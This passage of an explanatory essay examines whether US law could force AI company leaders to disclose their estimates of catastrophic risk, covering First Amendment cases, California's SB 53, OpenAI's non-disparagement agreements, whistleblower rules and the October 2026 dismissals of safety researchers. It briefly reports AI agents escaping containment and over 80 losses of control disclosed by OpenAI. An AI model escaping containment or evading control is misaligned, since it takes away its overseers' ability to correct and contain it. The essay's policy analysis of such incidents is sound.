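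*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed that rule. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. By five votes to four, the Court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because the notice described services the centers did not provide and abortion was a controversial subject. It also rejected a second notice, for unlicensed centers, partly because California had not shown that the harm it wanted to prevent was more than "purely hypothetical". An AI company would surely quote those words against a disclosure law about extinction. But the Court added that it was not questioning familiar health and safety warnings.

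The closest precedent for a law requiring leaders to disclose their p(doom) is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had ordered large social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The state argued that it only wanted transparency about policies the companies already had. But the federal appeals court for the western states, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, held that the reports would force companies to reveal their opinions on contested subjects. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest. California settled the case in 2025 and gave up those parts of the law. A state that demanded a leader's p(doom) could likewise argue that it was only asking for an opinion the person already holds, but the court rejected a similar argument in *X Corp.*

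The same court reached a similar result in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a case more relevant to companies' official risk assessments. California had required online services to assess how their designs might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the danger. The court thought the law made companies give opinions on a disputed question and pushed them to censor. Whether a model can help build a biological weapon is less a matter of contested opinion, but a company might still argue that the state is making it speculate.

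| What a law might require | What kind of statement it is | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| How often a company's models escaped from tests | Fact about its own conduct | Probably upheld |
| A model's results on a specified safety test | Fact about a product | Probably upheld |
| The company's assessment of catastrophic risk from a model | Facts mixed with judgment | Uncertain |
| The chief executive's p(doom) | Personal opinion | Probably struck down |
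| The chief executive's stance on human survival | Personal belief | Almost certainly struck down |

A state could reply that no interest is more compelling than human survival. But it would have to show that publishing the number makes people safer and that a milder rule, such as mandatory testing, would not work as well. That would be hard, since a leader could comply by writing "I don't know". A compulsory statement in favor of humanity would be even less useful, since successionists could sign it.

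A congressional committee may be able to obtain an answer that a statute could not force a leader to publish. In the 1950s the Supreme Court let Congress question witnesses about their political associations in some cases, but warned that Congress could not expose private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. AI leaders' views on the dangers of their companies' products are much more relevant to legislation than most of what Congress asked about then.

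### A second prospectus

Requiring companies to publish risk assessments is easier to defend legally than requiring individuals to disclose their beliefs. Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. But the company chooses the method and need not give a probability. The assessments also cover one model at a time, so a developer could repeatedly publish reassuring summaries without disclosing what it expects from the superintelligence it hopes to build.

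Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business school dean, has proposed a "Public Risk Statement" based on a register of 103 AI risks, which he compiled with the charity Oxfam from investigations, court cases and news reports. The people he mentions include someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on AI. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to explain who checks its AI systems' work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule the AI. He justifies the proposal by citing Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation.

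His statement would be easier to verify than a p(doom) because much of it concerns harm that has already happened. For the same reason, it would reveal little about extinction. He proposed that Anthropic file it voluntarily, which raises no constitutional problem but leaves the company free to ignore him.

A company could add a section on catastrophe based on an anonymous annual survey of its safety staff, without asking its chief executive to disclose a personal view. The survey question would name the event and the deadline, and the company would publish the results. In a hypothetical example, 60 employees might give a median probability of 8% for human extinction by 2040, with a quarter of them giving more than 25%, compared with a median of 5% the year before. Outsiders could compare the results with what the chief executive tells interviewers. Employees who depend on the company's share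 price might understate the risk, though less than they would under their own names.

### Rules that keep insiders quiet

Employees can reveal what leaders say in private without waiting for a subpoena, but they may lose money by doing so. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed, according to a Vox report that month. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

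Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents with such provisions that bore his signature, though executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to disparage the company, and told those who had signed that they were free to raise safety concerns.

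Secret agreements like these make silence misleading. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 30 because they are frightened of what it is building, and 27 of those 30 sign an agreement. The public hears from three critics and concludes that nearly everyone left on good terms. If people knew about the agreements, they could give the silence less weight, but those who signed had promised not to mention them.

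Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded in June 2024 with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or threats of retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

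However, the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with suitable authority inside the company. Coxon, who worked on pretraining and posted on X, would probably have met neither condition. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report violations of the law.

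An executive's private p(doom) isn't by itself evidence of a specific danger. Disclosing it would be much more likely to qualify for protection if it showed that the company had published a false statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. If the company had misled investors, the employee could also go to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If the SEC collected $100 million, the employee would receive at least $10 million, which might make up for the lost equity.

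### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

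The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

Both sides could be partly right. A company that lets evaluators see its unreleased models needs rules about what staff may pass on, and a safety researcher can break those rules with good intentions. But after three people lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, at least one of them over contact with an evaluator, their colleagues may tell evaluators less, whatever OpenAI intended. To judge the two accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the policy allowed, and whether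 OpenAI had fired people in other teams for similar breaches.

A month earlier, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had asked Altman in writing whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood Research for their audit. The dismissals make that question more important and expose a gap in SB 53, whose list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, so legislators who want independent testing to work have good reason to add evaluators to the list.

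### What insiders can establish

Leaders can describe their own beliefs, but only someone else can show that they say different things to different people. An employee can report what the chief executive said in a meeting, and an email can prove it. Insiders can also reveal that a safety team asked for computing power and didn't get it, or that staff warned of an accident before it happened.

The best recent example concerns events rather than beliefs. After the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI employee told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Senator Blumenthal quoted the remark in his September letter and used it to ask for a full list of cases in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. The more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California's attorney general support the remark, though nobody has shown that it led to that disclosure.

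Insiders are less reliable about what a leader thinks. They hear fragments, often secondhand, and a chief executive may sound more frightened when talking to a worried safety team than to the finance department. People who speak out also differ from those who stay, and some have grievances or shares in a competitor. One person's recollection of a private remark is therefore weak evidence by itself, but several independent recollections supported by a document would be strong evidence.

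Testimony and insiders' reports are more useful together. A senator who asks a chief executive to state their p(doom) will probably hear that nobody can know. But if an employee has told the committee's staff that the executive put the risk at 25% in a meeting on a particular date, the senator can ask the executive to confirm or deny it under oath and to say who else was in the room.
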